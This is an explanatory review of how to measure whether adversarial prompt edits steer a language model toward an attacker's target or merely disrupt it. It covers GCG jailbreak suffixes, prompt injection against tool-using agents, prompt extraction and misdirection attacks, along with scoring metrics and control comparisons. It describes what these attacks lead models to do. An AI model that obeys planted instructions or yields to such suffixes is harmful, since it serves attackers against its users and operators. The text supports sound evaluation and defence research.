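# Measuring whether adversarial prompt edits steer a model or merely disrupt its output

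## Steering, disruption and how attacks are scored

Small changes to a large language model's prompt, the text it receives, can greatly alter its reply. Some people make such changes deliberately to get behaviour that the model's operator does not want, and researchers usually report how often these attacks succeed. A high success rate can mean that the attacker got the reply they wanted, or only that the model stopped giving its usual one.

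In a hypothetical case, a visitor to a gardening website asks its chatbot to name one vegetable to sow in April. Without interference, the chatbot recommends carrots. A seed seller wants it to recommend leeks and has found a way to add a few characters to the visitor's question. One set of characters makes the chatbot recommend leeks, another makes it recommend peas, and a third makes it produce broken words and stray brackets.

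The added characters are an *adversarial prompt edit*, a change to a model's text input chosen to cause behaviour the operator does not want. Such an edit can add, replace or reword tokens. The carrot reply is the *clean output*, which is what the model produces for the unedited input, and a recommendation of leeks is the *target*. All three edited replies differ from the clean output, but only the leek reply shows *target-directed movement*. The broken words probably differ from the clean output most, so a measure of *raw output change* would rank them as the strongest effect.

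*Steering* here means a change in output toward the target that is larger than the change a matched control edit produces. The control is needed because random characters of the same length might also make the model mention leeks, in which case the seller's choice of characters would not explain the result. *Disruption* means a change that brings the output no nearer the target. *Damage* is a loss of coherence, relevance or correctness, and it can accompany steering or disruption. The pea reply is disruption without damage, because peas are a sound answer to the visitor's question.

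### Edits, jailbreaks and judges

Researchers were editing text to fool models before today's chatbots appeared. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) traces Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which swaps tokens to steer what a model writes, back to HotFlip, a 2018 method that replaced tokens to change the label a language model gives a text. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which produces an *optimised suffix*, a string of tokens that the attacker adds to the end of a request. GCG tries out replacement tokens and keeps those that raise the probability of a chosen opening to the reply, usually a phrase that agrees to help. The resulting suffix tends to look like nonsense to a human reader.

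Zou and colleagues built GCG for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In *prompt injection*, a related attack, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email or a web page. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) separates the two by what the attacker wants. A jailbreaker is typically the user and seeks prohibited content. Someone who injects a prompt wants the model to carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's, or in addition to it.

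The usual score for both is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts, or of requests, that count as successful under a stated rule. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading because most published rates are the share of the attacker's *goals* met in at least one attempt, and a researcher may have made many attempts at each goal. The *judge* applies the rule to each reply and returns a yes or a no. It may be a person, a phrase search, a trained classifier or another language model.

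Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish the judge from the definition of success it is meant to apply. They remark that one could define undesirable behaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that definition without error, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety. Whether an ASR measures control of the model therefore depends on how the researchers defined success, not only on whether the judge is accurate.

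### Targeted and untargeted attacks

The distinction between causing a chosen output and causing any wrong output is older than language models. An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. A targeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives an altered picture the particular wrong label that the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. If the list has 1,000 labels, 999 of them count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack.

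Both goals are easy to check. In the 2025 position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues describe that period as having clear aims and simple limits, such as causing a misclassification while changing no pixel by more than 8/255 of its range. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, define the general problem as finding the largest change in a model's output that any permitted change to its input can cause. For a classifier, the output change is whether the label differs, and the definition does not include which wrong label the attacker wants.

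That is a reasonable way to study stability, and disruption is what an untargeted attacker wants. But an untargeted score can overstate how much control an attacker has. In the gardening example, the seed seller would have three successes out of three if every reply other than carrots counted, but only one if the reply had to be leeks.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, reports both kinds of score. It tests agents, which are language models that can call tools such as an email client or a banking service. Each of its 629 security cases pairs a task from the user with a goal from the attacker, who plants an instruction in the data that the agent reads. Fixed checks then inspect the final state of the simulated accounts and mailboxes. The *targeted* ASR is the share of cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's actions. *Utility under attack*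 is the share in which it solved the user's task without adversarial side effects, and Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes report the remainder as the *untargeted* ASR.

Untargeted ASR should be reported alongside the agent's performance without an attack, because only the drop from that baseline can be attributed to the attack. The models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024 solved fewer than 66% of the user tasks when they were not under attack. An injection that had no effect would therefore still give such an agent an untargeted ASR of about a third or more, due entirely to the agent's own failures.

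### Four possible outcomes

Reaching the target and keeping the output in good order are separate matters, so an edited reply can land in any of four places.

| | Output intact | Output damaged |
|---|---|---|
| **Target reached** | The chatbot recommends leeks in an ordinary sentence. | The chatbot repeats "leeks" forty times among broken words. |
| **Target not reached** | The chatbot recommends peas, or still recommends carrots. | The chatbot produces only broken words and stray brackets. |

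Replies that reach the target are evidence of steering if control edits rarely reach it too. Forty repetitions of "leeks" would not persuade a customer but might trigger an order from a program that scans the reply for a product name, so whether they would satisfy the seed seller depends on the seller's goal.

For an agent, the natural test of an intact output is whether the user's task still gets done. *SecOPD* (2026), a defence against prompt injection that its developers tested on AgentDojo, reports the user's success under injection and the attacker's success separately and notes that they are not mutually exclusive. An agent can pay the user's bill and also send the attacker's email. Both tasks can also fail. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were easier to attack on the whole, and that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even after an injection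 has taken hold. A low targeted ASR may therefore come from an agent that isn't capable enough to complete the attacker's goal, and the user's task still goes undone.

### Why jailbreaks are the hard case

A jailbreak rarely aims for one particular string. Zou and colleagues tested their method, GCG, in two ways. The first test required the model to output an exact harmful string. The second required any reasonable attempt at following a harmful instruction, which is a looser requirement and may need human judgement to score. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, GCG scored 57% on the strings and 56% on the instructions, while AutoPrompt, an earlier search method they ran for comparison, scored 3% and 45%. On Vicuna-7B, GCG scored 88% and 99%, and AutoPrompt scored 25% and 95%. The Vicuna instruction results alone would make the two methods look nearly equal.

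The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of target width, because the items and the set-up also differed. For the exact strings, the optimised tokens made up the user's whole prompt, whereas for the instructions they followed a request that already described the behaviour. Jailbreaks typically use the second set-up, which makes them hard to interpret because the request already directs the model towards the target and the edit may only need to suppress the refusal.

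Many evaluations have used an even broader definition of success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) criticises earlier automated scoring for counting a jailbreak as successful whenever the reply did not explicitly refuse, and Rando and colleagues observe that many judges still default to this rule even when the content is harmless. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, includes "harmful, unintended, or policy-violating responses" in its definition of a jailbreak, so gibberish would surely count as an unintended response.

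Counting any non-refusal as a successful jailbreak is like counting any wrong label as a successful attack on an image classifier. A useful answer counts, but so do a confidently wrong answer, a change of subject and a string of broken words. Schwinn and colleagues describe a grey area between outright refusal, replies that agree but are incorrect, and explicitly harmful content. A rule that looks only for refusals counts everything in that area as success, so it scores an attack with a specific aim as if it were untargeted.

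Judges sometimes mistakenly count damaged replies as successful attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a team whose judge flagged as successful some replies that contained only markers for an unknown token or the end of the text; the team then filtered such replies out. They suspect that nonsense suffixes are especially prone to this error, because a suffix that confuses the model may produce rambling replies that a judge mistakes for compliance. Better judges have not eliminated the problem. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) finds that evaluators do much worse on a test set that excludes refusals and keeps the remaining, ambiguous replies.

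In the original GCG experiments, when Zou and colleagues joined three suffixes into one long one, the attack success rate rose from 47.4% to 79.6% against GPT-3.5 but fell from 29.1% to 24.2% against GPT-4. They report that GPT-4 more often failed to understand the input and responded with a request for clarification. These requests are not refusals, so they could have raised the GPT-4 figure if every non-refusal had counted as a success.

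The opening phrase that the search optimizes for is a proxy too. Zou and colleagues note that an edit telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make an agreeable first word more likely, so they chose an opening that repeats the request, which ties the search more closely to the content. Hofer and colleagues instead score attacks without using the proxy. Their GCG search optimizes for a sentence in which the agent agrees to the attacker's task, but they count a success only if the environment shows that the agent performed it. By that standard, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time on the small open model Qwen3-4B, and a method in which another language model writes the injections succeeded 45.2% of the time.

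Researchers who test attacks on agents still have to choose how broadly to define success. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of another injection defence, distinguishes strict success, where the agent completes the attacker's goal with the required details, from relaxed success, which also includes attempts with wrong or missing details. A payment to the wrong account would count only as relaxed success, since the agent acted on the attacker's instruction but did not send the attacker the money.

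### Goals other than jailbreaks

Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, set out to show what else an optimised prompt could do. Working mostly with LLaMA2-7b-chat, they optimised edits for extraction (the model repeats its confidential instructions), misdirection (it offers a refund it has no authority to give, or a link chosen by the attacker), control (it ends the conversation at once) and denial of service. They also produced edits that made the model refuse whatever request came before them. A rule that counts any non-refusal as success would score these edits as complete failures, although they produced exactly the output the attacker intended.

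In their simplest demonstration, which is harmless, they chose a sequence of random numbers in advance and searched for a prompt edit that would make the model output it. The probability of that sequence was 0% with the ordinary prompt and 100% with the edited one. A disrupted model would almost never produce those numbers by chance, so the result is good evidence of steering, whereas a non-refusal would not be.

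For most of these goals, Geiping and colleagues defined attack success rate (ASR) as the overlap between the reply and the target string, averaged over 50 replies. This ties the score to a target, but a rate of 50% could mean the model gives the whole string half the time or half the string every time.

In the denial-of-service attack, the damage serves the attacker's purpose, which is to waste the operator's computing resources. The search aimed for a reply that repeats a greeting many times. The model soon abandoned the greeting and produced gibberish, with replies averaging 6,019 tokens instead of the usual 128. Much of that output is off target if the attack is scored on the greeting, but the attack worked very well if it is scored on reply length. Whether the result counts as steering or disruption depends on which of the two the attacker cared about.

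### Who needs the distinction

People who develop attacks have the most direct need to distinguish steering from disruption, because claiming that a method controls a model requires evidence of movement toward a target, not just a change in output. Defenders need the distinction for a more practical reason, since a filter for incoherent text may catch a good deal of gibberish but will do little about a fluent reply that serves the attacker. They can also misread their own good results. *Render Before Reading* reports an attack success rate of zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default instructions, but the records showed that the agent often put off financial actions whose details were incomplete, so the zero was probably due partly to hesitation rather than resistance. The researchers then switched to instructions to act without asking for clarification.

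People who estimate risk want to know what an attacker would gain. A handful of competent answers might help an attacker more than a thousand non-refusals of garbled text, which are useless.

Disruption still harms people who depend on the system. If an attack stops an agent from paying a customer's rent, the rent goes unpaid even if the attacker fails to get the money. Debenedetti and colleagues treat utility under attack as a measure of robustness to denial of service. For most of the models they tested, utility was 10 to 25 percentage points lower when an injection was present.

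## Measures of output change and of movement toward a target

Researchers measure the effect of a prompt edit by how far the output moved from the clean output, how much closer it came to the target, or how much worse it became. Each measure needs outputs in a comparable form. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options. For free text, they can compare the strings character by character or turn each reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An embedding is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and researchers use the distance between two points as a proxy for the difference in meaning.

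### Raw output change

The simplest measure for a fixed set of answers is the *flip rate*, the share of prompts on which the edited answer differs from the clean one. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), which examines how to tell the effect of a particular prompt change from a model's general sensitivity to rewording, calls flip rate coarse. Flip rate counts every change of answer equally and misses any shift in probability that leaves the top answer in place. For example, a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 does not count as a flip.

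Two other measures use the probabilities themselves. Write P(k) for the probability of answer k under the clean prompt and Q(k) for its probability under the edited prompt. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* (KL) is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) · log [P(k) / Q(k)]

summed over all the answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit, and swapping P and Q generally changes the result. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD) removes that asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

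JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) runs from 0 to 1 when computed with base-2 logarithms. The fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.85 gives a JSD of about 0.02 and a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of about 0.05 (in natural logarithms), so both measures detect a change that flip rate misses.

Neither KL nor JSD shows which option gained probability. Suppose the gardening chatbot gives carrots a probability of 0.8, and leeks and peas 0.1 each. One edit swaps the probabilities of carrots and leeks, and another swaps carrots and peas. Both edits have a KL of 1.46 and a JSD of 0.45, although only the first helps the seed seller.

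KL and JSD also require the model's next-token probabilities. Yang and colleagues note that these are unavailable for closed models such as Claude and not meaningful for open-ended text. When a reply is a paragraph long, the probabilities of its first token reveal little about the rest.

For free text, string similarity is an alternative that takes less computation. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) made small changes to images and compared the replies of models that answer questions about pictures. They used the Ratcliff-Obershelp method, which finds the longest run of characters that two strings share, then repeats the search on either side of it. The similarity is 2M/T, where M is the total number of matched characters and T is the combined length of the strings. It ranges from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). They counted a reply as changed if its similarity to the reply to the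 original image fell below 0.85.

This measure can mistake rewording for a change of substance. "Sow carrots in April." has a similarity of 0.75 to "Sow leeks in April." and only 0.51 to "In April, sow carrots.", so the reply that keeps the recommendation counts as the bigger change. Liu and Lao saw the same problem. For one of their models, Qwen2-VL-2B, string similarity counted all the replies to altered images as changed, but a language-model judge found a substantial or complete change in only 56.2% of them. Many of the other replies differed mainly in wording.

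### Movement toward the target

When the target is a particular string, the natural measure is the gain in its log-probability:

gain = log p(target | edited prompt) − log p(target | clean prompt)

A positive gain means the edit made the target more likely. The gain can't exceed −log p(target | clean prompt), which it reaches when the target becomes certain, and it has no lower limit. In the chatbot example, the carrot-leek swap has a gain of 2.1 for leeks and the carrot-pea swap has a gain of zero, so the gain distinguishes the two edits, which KL and JSD could not.

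However, the gain depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. An edit that raises the target's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand has a gain of 6.9, over three times that of the carrot-leek swap, but the model will still almost never produce the target.

With embeddings, researchers can measure movement as distance. Let y be the clean output, y′ the edited output and t the target, and let |t − y| stand for the distance between t and y. Then

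projection = (y′ − y) · (t − y) / |t − y|

gap closed = |t − y| − |t − y′|

The projection is how far the output moved along the straight line from the clean output toward the target, ignoring sideways movement. It lies between minus and plus the raw change. The gap closed is the reduction in distance to the target. It reaches its maximum, |t − y|, only when the output lands exactly on the target. Dividing the gap closed by |t − y| gives the *share* of the gap closed.

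In an illustration with invented numbers, the clean output is at (0, 0), the target is at (10, 0), and two edits move the output to different places.

| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edited output | (6, 3) | (0.5, 8) |
| Raw change | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Projection | 6 | 0.5 |
| Distance left to the target | 5 | 12.4 |
| Gap closed | 5 (50%) | −2.4 (−24%) |
| Nearer the target than the clean output? | Yes | No |

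Edit B ranks first by raw change, but edit A ranks first by both projection and gap closed. Edit B has a small positive projection but a negative gap closed, because its sideways movement left the output farther from the target than at the start. Gap closed can never be larger than projection.

Projection and gap closed also treat overshooting differently. An output at (25, 0) has a projection of 25 and a gap closed of −5. Gap closed is the better measure if the attacker wants one particular output, because going past it is a failure, while projection is better if the attacker wants as much of something as possible, such as a longer reply.

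*SteerTrace* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap closed by an attack that makes small changes to the camera images given to robot-control models. The target is the largest value in the dataset for one component of the robot's action. The paper takes the distance between the clean action and that value, subtracts the distance that remains under attack, and averages the result over the steps of the planned movement. With only one component, the action cannot move sideways, so gap closed and projection agree unless the action overshoots the target. The paper's other score, the target direction shift, is a projection of this kind expressed as a percentage of half the action's range.

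A further option is to ask whether the edited output lies nearer the target than the clean output. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, used this comparison to search for small edits to a robot's written instructions. At each camera image, they recorded the actions that the robot's model chose under the original instruction, under a direct instruction to do the attacker's task, and under the edited instruction. They then calculated

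margin = (squared distance to the clean actions − squared distance to the target actions) / squared distance between the clean and target actions

leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The margin is −1 when the edited instruction produces the clean actions and +1 when it produces the target actions. Because the distances are squared, a little algebra reduces it to twice the projection, as a share of the whole gap, minus one. Edit A in the illustration has a margin of 0.2 and edit B one of −0.9. A positive margin therefore means that the output has passed the halfway point, and the margin ignores sideways movement just as the projection does. Puthumanaillam and colleagues added a separate term for distance to the target, which does penalise sideways movement.

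In tests on one robot model, searches that used only the distance to the target succeeded 71.6% of the time. Also using the distance to the clean actions raised the success rate to 95.1%, so measuring both distances helped, at least for that search.

The halfway threshold is demanding, since an output at (3, 0) has closed 30% of the gap but is still nearer the clean output. It is also arbitrary, because the behaviour may not change at the midpoint.

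Regression can measure direction when researchers can apply an edit in two opposite ways. Yang and colleagues swapped the gender of people in short biographies and asked the model whether each person was a professor or a nurse. They coded a swap to female as d = +1 and a swap to male as d = −1, and fitted

Δ = β · d + error

where Δ is the change in the model's score for "professor" relative to "nurse". The sign of the coefficient β gives the direction of the average effect and its size gives the strength, in the same units as the score. It can take any value. If the two directions have equal numbers of cases, a shift that occurs in both, such as a general effect of having edited the text at all, cancels out.

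A researcher studying an attack could compare edits optimised for leeks with edits optimised against them. But many attacks have no natural opposite. Also, because β is an average, it can be near zero when an edit has strong but opposite effects on different prompts.

### Random movement in many dimensions

Directed measures are useful partly because an arbitrary change rarely scores well on them. A displacement of length r in a uniformly random direction in n dimensions is as likely to point toward the target as away from it, so its average projection onto the target direction is zero. On average, its squared length is divided equally among n perpendicular directions, so the root-mean-square projection is r/√n.

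For a displacement of length 8, like that of edit B, the typical projection is 5.7 in two dimensions but only 0.25 in 1,000 dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, fewer than one random displacement in a thousand would project toward the target by more than a tenth of its length. A large projection is therefore unlikely to occur by chance if displacements are random in this sense.

A random displacement usually gives a negative gap closed, because it is almost entirely perpendicular to the direction of the target and so increases the distance to it. If the target is 10 units away, a random displacement of length 8 leaves the output about 12.8 units from it, a gap closed of −2.8. Researchers who use this measure therefore can't assume that a control edit will score zero, and an adversarial edit that does score zero has done better than chance.

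Dai and colleagues' results with random noise fit the argument. Noise of the same maximum strength as their attack shifted the robot's action along the target axis by an average of at most 1.6% of half its range, in either direction. Because shifts in opposite directions cancel in this average, it is evidence that the noise had no consistent direction, but the shifts at individual steps may have been larger.

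The argument depends on every direction being equally likely, which is probably not true of language model outputs. Texts differ a great deal along some directions in an embedding space and hardly at all along others. A model given a garbled prompt tends to do one of a few things, such as answer anyway, refuse, ask what the user meant or produce gibberish. If displacements vary along ten directions instead of 1,000, and the target lies along one of them, the typical projection of a displacement of length 8 onto the target direction rises from 0.25 to 2.5.

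There is some indirect evidence of such unevenness. In the robot models that Dai and colleagues attacked, a single direction accounted for 41–66% of the squared size of the change in internal states. But an optimised attack produced that change, and random noise might spread more evenly.

Results from image generation also suggest that two changes covering the same distance can differ in difficulty. Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, added optimised suffixes to prompts to make an image generator replace one object with another. All ten attempts to turn a swan on a lake into a horse failed, whereas the reverse change succeeded 90% of the time. The distance between two embeddings is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the difference on its own.

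A more serious exception occurs when the clean output is at the end of a scale. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, an edit can lower that rate by up to 99 percentage points but can raise it by only one. Almost anything that disturbs the model will lower the refusal rate, so random edits will, on average, move the model away from refusal. If the scale runs only from refusal to compliance, and broken replies can pass for compliance, a directed measure captures little more than raw change.

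In a jailbreak, the clean output is usually a firm refusal. The scoring scale has only one dimension, so high dimensionality can't guard against chance movement toward the target. A comparison with random edits on the same requests is therefore essential.

### When directed measures mislead

Even a large movement toward the target can fail to produce the target behaviour, and one reason is the choice of embedding. Shahgir and colleagues guided their search with

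score = cosine similarity to the target prompt − cosine similarity to the original prompt

calculated from text embeddings. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings and runs from −1 to 1, so the score runs from −2 to 2. Every search tried to raise this score, but only 26.4% of 1,000 attacks with their better method led the generator to produce mostly images that matched the target. The score also includes a term for leaving the original prompt behind, so part of any increase may come from that alone. Shahgir and colleagues in fact set the weight on the target to zero when they wanted to imitate an untargeted attack.

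They then compared several ways of sorting the finished images into those that matched the target, those that matched the original prompt, and those that matched neither. In an attempt to replace a backpack in a forest with a cabin, for instance, some images showed people in a forest. Three people labelled 200 samples. A classifier based on CLIP, a model that embeds text and images in a common space, agreed with the majority label on 62% of them, while InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images, agreed on 79%. Distance in an embedding space can thus be a poor guide to what a person would see, so researchers should check it against human labels before relying on it.

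Real movement may also be too small to matter. In Yang and colleagues' test of 4,472 biographies on the model Qwen3-32B, swapping the gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, in a regression that combined swaps in both directions. That multiplies the odds by about 0.6, and the statistical evidence for the shift was very strong. But scores varied between biographies with a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 rarely switched the model's answer between professor and nurse. Gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did.

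The movement in this test was in the predicted direction and exceeded its control, so it meets the definition of steering, but the answers showed almost no change. An attacker who needs the model to give a different answer would gain very little from it. Reports of a directed measure should therefore include the rate at which the target behaviour occurs.

If researchers detect the target by searching for a word or phrase, they may count replies that only repeat it from the input. A chatbot that replies "I don't understand why you mention leeks" has moved toward the target in wording only. Liu and Lao avoided counting such repetition by counting target content only if it was absent from the model's reply to the unaltered image. This works in their experiment because the user's question stays the same and the attacker changes only the pixels.

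The same rule would not be enough for a prompt edit, because the edit can contain the target phrase and the model may simply repeat it. The clean reply would not show this, since the clean prompt lacks the edit. Puthumanaillam and colleagues instead listed target words, synonyms and spelling variants before each search, and rejected any edited instruction that contained one. A control edit that mentions the target phrase without asking for it would show how often the model merely repeats the phrase when an attack has to name its target, as many prompt injections do.

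Log-probability has a related weakness when researchers measure only the start of a reply. Ideally, the gain for a jailbreak would use the total probability of every reply that satisfies the request. *AdvPrefix* (2024) defines the attacker's aim this way and contrasts it with the usual shortcut, which GCG also takes, of maximising the probability of one chosen opening. That probability covers every reply with the opening, including those that are incomplete or don't answer the request. The measured gain would be the same even if the model agreed to help and then refused or produced nonsense.

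*AdvPrefix* also describes the shortcut as too restrictive. A model can answer a request fully without using the chosen opening, so a low gain doesn't prove that an edit failed to steer the model, just as a high gain doesn't prove that it succeeded.

Robots present a similar difficulty because a good score at one moment may not lead to the attacker's outcome. Each action changes what the camera sees next, and the edited instruction has to keep producing suitable actions from those new positions. When Puthumanaillam and colleagues scored candidate edits on a fixed set of images, their search succeeded 54.8% of the time. Their full method, which added images from the robot's own attempts under the edited instructions, reached the 95.1% mentioned above. They judged success by the final position of the objects, not by the margin.

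### Damage

To find out whether a reply has fallen apart, researchers can calculate its *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp [−(1/N) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)]

where N is the number of tokens. The minimum is 1, for text that the model predicts with certainty, and there is no upper limit. A score of 50 means that the text was on average as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The scoring model should be separate from the model under attack, which may find its own broken output quite predictable.

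High perplexity can indicate broken words and stray brackets, but a correct reply full of Latin plant names may also score high. Forty repetitions of "leeks" would probably score low, since each repetition makes the next easier to predict, and so would a fluent falsehood. It also matters whether researchers score the prompt or the output. Shahgir and colleagues found no strong correlation between a prompt's perplexity and the success of an attack on it, but this finding does not show whether the resulting output was damaged.

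Coherence has no standard formula. Usually a person or a language model rates each reply on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5, and the damage is the average rating of replies to the clean prompts minus that of replies to the edited prompts. On a 1-to-5 scale, damage can range from −4 to 4, and a negative value means the edit raised the average rating. These ratings can reflect repetition that perplexity does not detect, but a well-written answer to the wrong question may still receive the top rating. Some scoring rules therefore measure usefulness more directly. StrongREJECT, for example, scores how specific and convincing an answer is.

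Correctness is easier to define when each question has a known answer. The relative loss is

loss of accuracy = (clean accuracy − edited accuracy) / clean accuracy

The relative loss of accuracy is 0% if accuracy is unchanged, 100% if every answer to an edited prompt is wrong, and negative if the edit improves accuracy. On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses at random still gets about 25% right. If its clean accuracy was 90%, guessing would give a loss of 72%, so a value well below 100% can mean that the model does no better than chance.

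How researchers count refusals can change the figure even more. If an edited model refuses 50 of 100 questions and answers 45 of the other 50 correctly, its accuracy is 45% when researchers count refusals as wrong and 90% when they exclude them. The lower figure describes how useful the model is to someone who needs all 100 answers, and the higher one describes the quality of the answers it gives.

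With a jailbreak, there is no clean accuracy to compare with because the clean model refuses the request. To measure the *jailbreak tax*, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, researchers have to find out how well the same model would have answered those questions if it had not refused.

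## Controlled comparisons with random and meaning-preserving edits

A prompt edit changes several things at once. If the seed seller adds ten odd tokens to the end of a gardening question, the prompt becomes longer, the visitor's words no longer come last, and the chatbot receives text unlike its usual input. Any of these changes could alter the recommendation, whichever tokens the seller picked. A controlled comparison repeats some of the changes without the seller's chosen tokens and measures how much of the effect remains.

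### What each control rules out

Five controls are useful, and each removes a different explanation.

| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it tests | What to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Runs the unedited prompt again | Sampling noise | Sampling settings, number of replies, judge |
| Random edit | Fills the edited positions with random tokens | General fragility | Number, position and kind of tokens |
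| Paraphrase | Rewords the prompt but keeps its meaning | Sensitivity to wording | Share of tokens changed |
| Edit for another target | Runs the same optimiser toward a different output | Generic effects of optimisation | Length, starting tokens, number of steps |
| Random search | Tries many random edits and keeps the best | The number of attempts | Computing budget |

Researchers should sample the unedited prompt as often as the edited one, because chatbots usually choose their tokens partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. This matters even when researchers test an attack only on requests that the model has already refused. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time, screening it once will usually produce a refusal and put it in the test, where the model will then answer it one time in five without any edit.

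A *random-edit control* has the same size and position as the adversarial edit, but its content is random. The random tokens should come from the same pool that the optimiser used, since a model may react differently to ordinary letters than to fragments of code. For images, the control is random noise with the same maximum strength as the attack. Dai and colleagues used such noise with their robot-control models.

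Random tokens are a poor control for a fluent edit. When an attacker rewords a refused request and the model answers it, the natural control is an ordinary paraphrase, written without any attempt to get past the refusal. If the paraphrase works equally well, the refusal depended on the exact wording and the attacker's skill added little. For a planted instruction, an unrelated sentence of the same length would show the effect of inserting fluent text alone.

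Optimised text may also have effects that do not depend on its target. The seller could test for this by optimising one edit for leeks and another for peas, then counting how often each produces leeks. If both do so 30% of the time, the tokens are disrupting the chatbot's output regardless of the target. If the leek edit produces leeks 60% of the time and the pea edit 5%, the target accounts for most of the effect. In a jailbreak study, the second edit could aim for a harmless output, such as the random number sequence that Geiping and colleagues used. If that edit also stopped the model from refusing, the lost refusals would be a side effect of optimised text.

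The last control is a random search that tests as many edits as the attack does. GCG tests many candidate edits and keeps the best, and the best of a thousand random edits would also outperform a typical random edit. Comparing the two searches shows whether the attack's guidance, such as its use of gradients, improves on chance. An attack can fail this test and still count as steering, because a suffix found by luck that reliably produces leeks controls the chatbot just as well as one found with gradients. But researchers should retest the winning edit on new replies, because the best score among many candidates is partly luck.

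### Gender swaps and paraphrases

Yang and colleagues give the fullest example of a paraphrase control. They study bias audits, in which researchers change one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and attribute any change in the answer to that detail. This inference has the same weakness as inferences from adversarial edits. Changing the patient's gender also changes the prompt's wording, and the model may be reacting to the wording. In causal inference terms, such an edit is a compound treatment.

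The first test used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical benchmark, excluding questions where gender was clinically relevant. It covered two models derived from DeepSeek-R1. On the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, while paraphrasing one randomly chosen sentence changed 14.1%. A gap at least this large would arise about 27% of the time if gender swaps had no more effect than paraphrases (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrase comparison, the 14.9% would look like considerable bias.

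On the 70-billion-parameter model, gender swaps changed 7.4% of the answers and paraphrases changed 6.0%. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.04), so gender probably had some effect of its own. But paraphrases alone produced about four-fifths as many changes as gender swaps did.

Yang and colleagues matched each paraphrase to the gender swap by the share of tokens changed. They calculated this share by dividing the number of tokens that the swap inserted, deleted or replaced by the length of the original prompt. They then asked another model, GPT-5.2, for a paraphrase that changed the same share, told it how far off it was and let it try again, up to 50 times. They accepted a paraphrase within 0.5 percentage points of the target share. If none qualified, they generally took the closest one that did not exceed the target. In one 58-token patient message, the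 gender swap changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens changed by a paraphrase from 5% to 60%. The flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. A control that changes too little text will therefore make an edit look potent, while changing too much can hide a real effect.

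### Rechecking an earlier finding

Yang and colleagues then returned to MedPerturb, a benchmark whose developers had concluded that gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. It contains 100 patient descriptions. For each, the model answers whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they need resources such as laboratory tests. Each edit swapped the patient's gender, removed all signs of gender, added uncertain phrases such as "maybe", or added colourful language such as exclamations.

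Four edits, three questions, two Llama 3.1 models and five measures of change gave 120 comparisons with matched paraphrases. If no edit had any extra effect, a 5% threshold would still produce about six positive results by chance. Yang and colleagues therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, dividing the threshold by 12, the number of comparisons in each group. Only five comparisons remained significant, all involving colourful language on the smaller model and none involving gender.

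The largest of these effects was on the question about managing at home, where colourful language changed the answer 17 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. The paraphrases matched the size of the edits less closely here, because colourful edits often changed the text more than any paraphrase could. In an extreme case, the edit made 222 token changes to a 58-token message, and the closest acceptable paraphrase made 142. This mismatch inflates the difference, but Yang and colleagues doubt that it explains the whole effect, since half of the paraphrases for colourful edits reached at least 97% of the intended size.

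A simpler control began every description with a sentence about a family member coming to the appointment. Colourful language changed answers more often than this control did, by 26 percentage points on the smaller model and 10 on the larger one. Compared with matched paraphrases, the differences were 17 and 2 points, so most of the apparent effect on the larger model disappeared when the control edit was of similar size.

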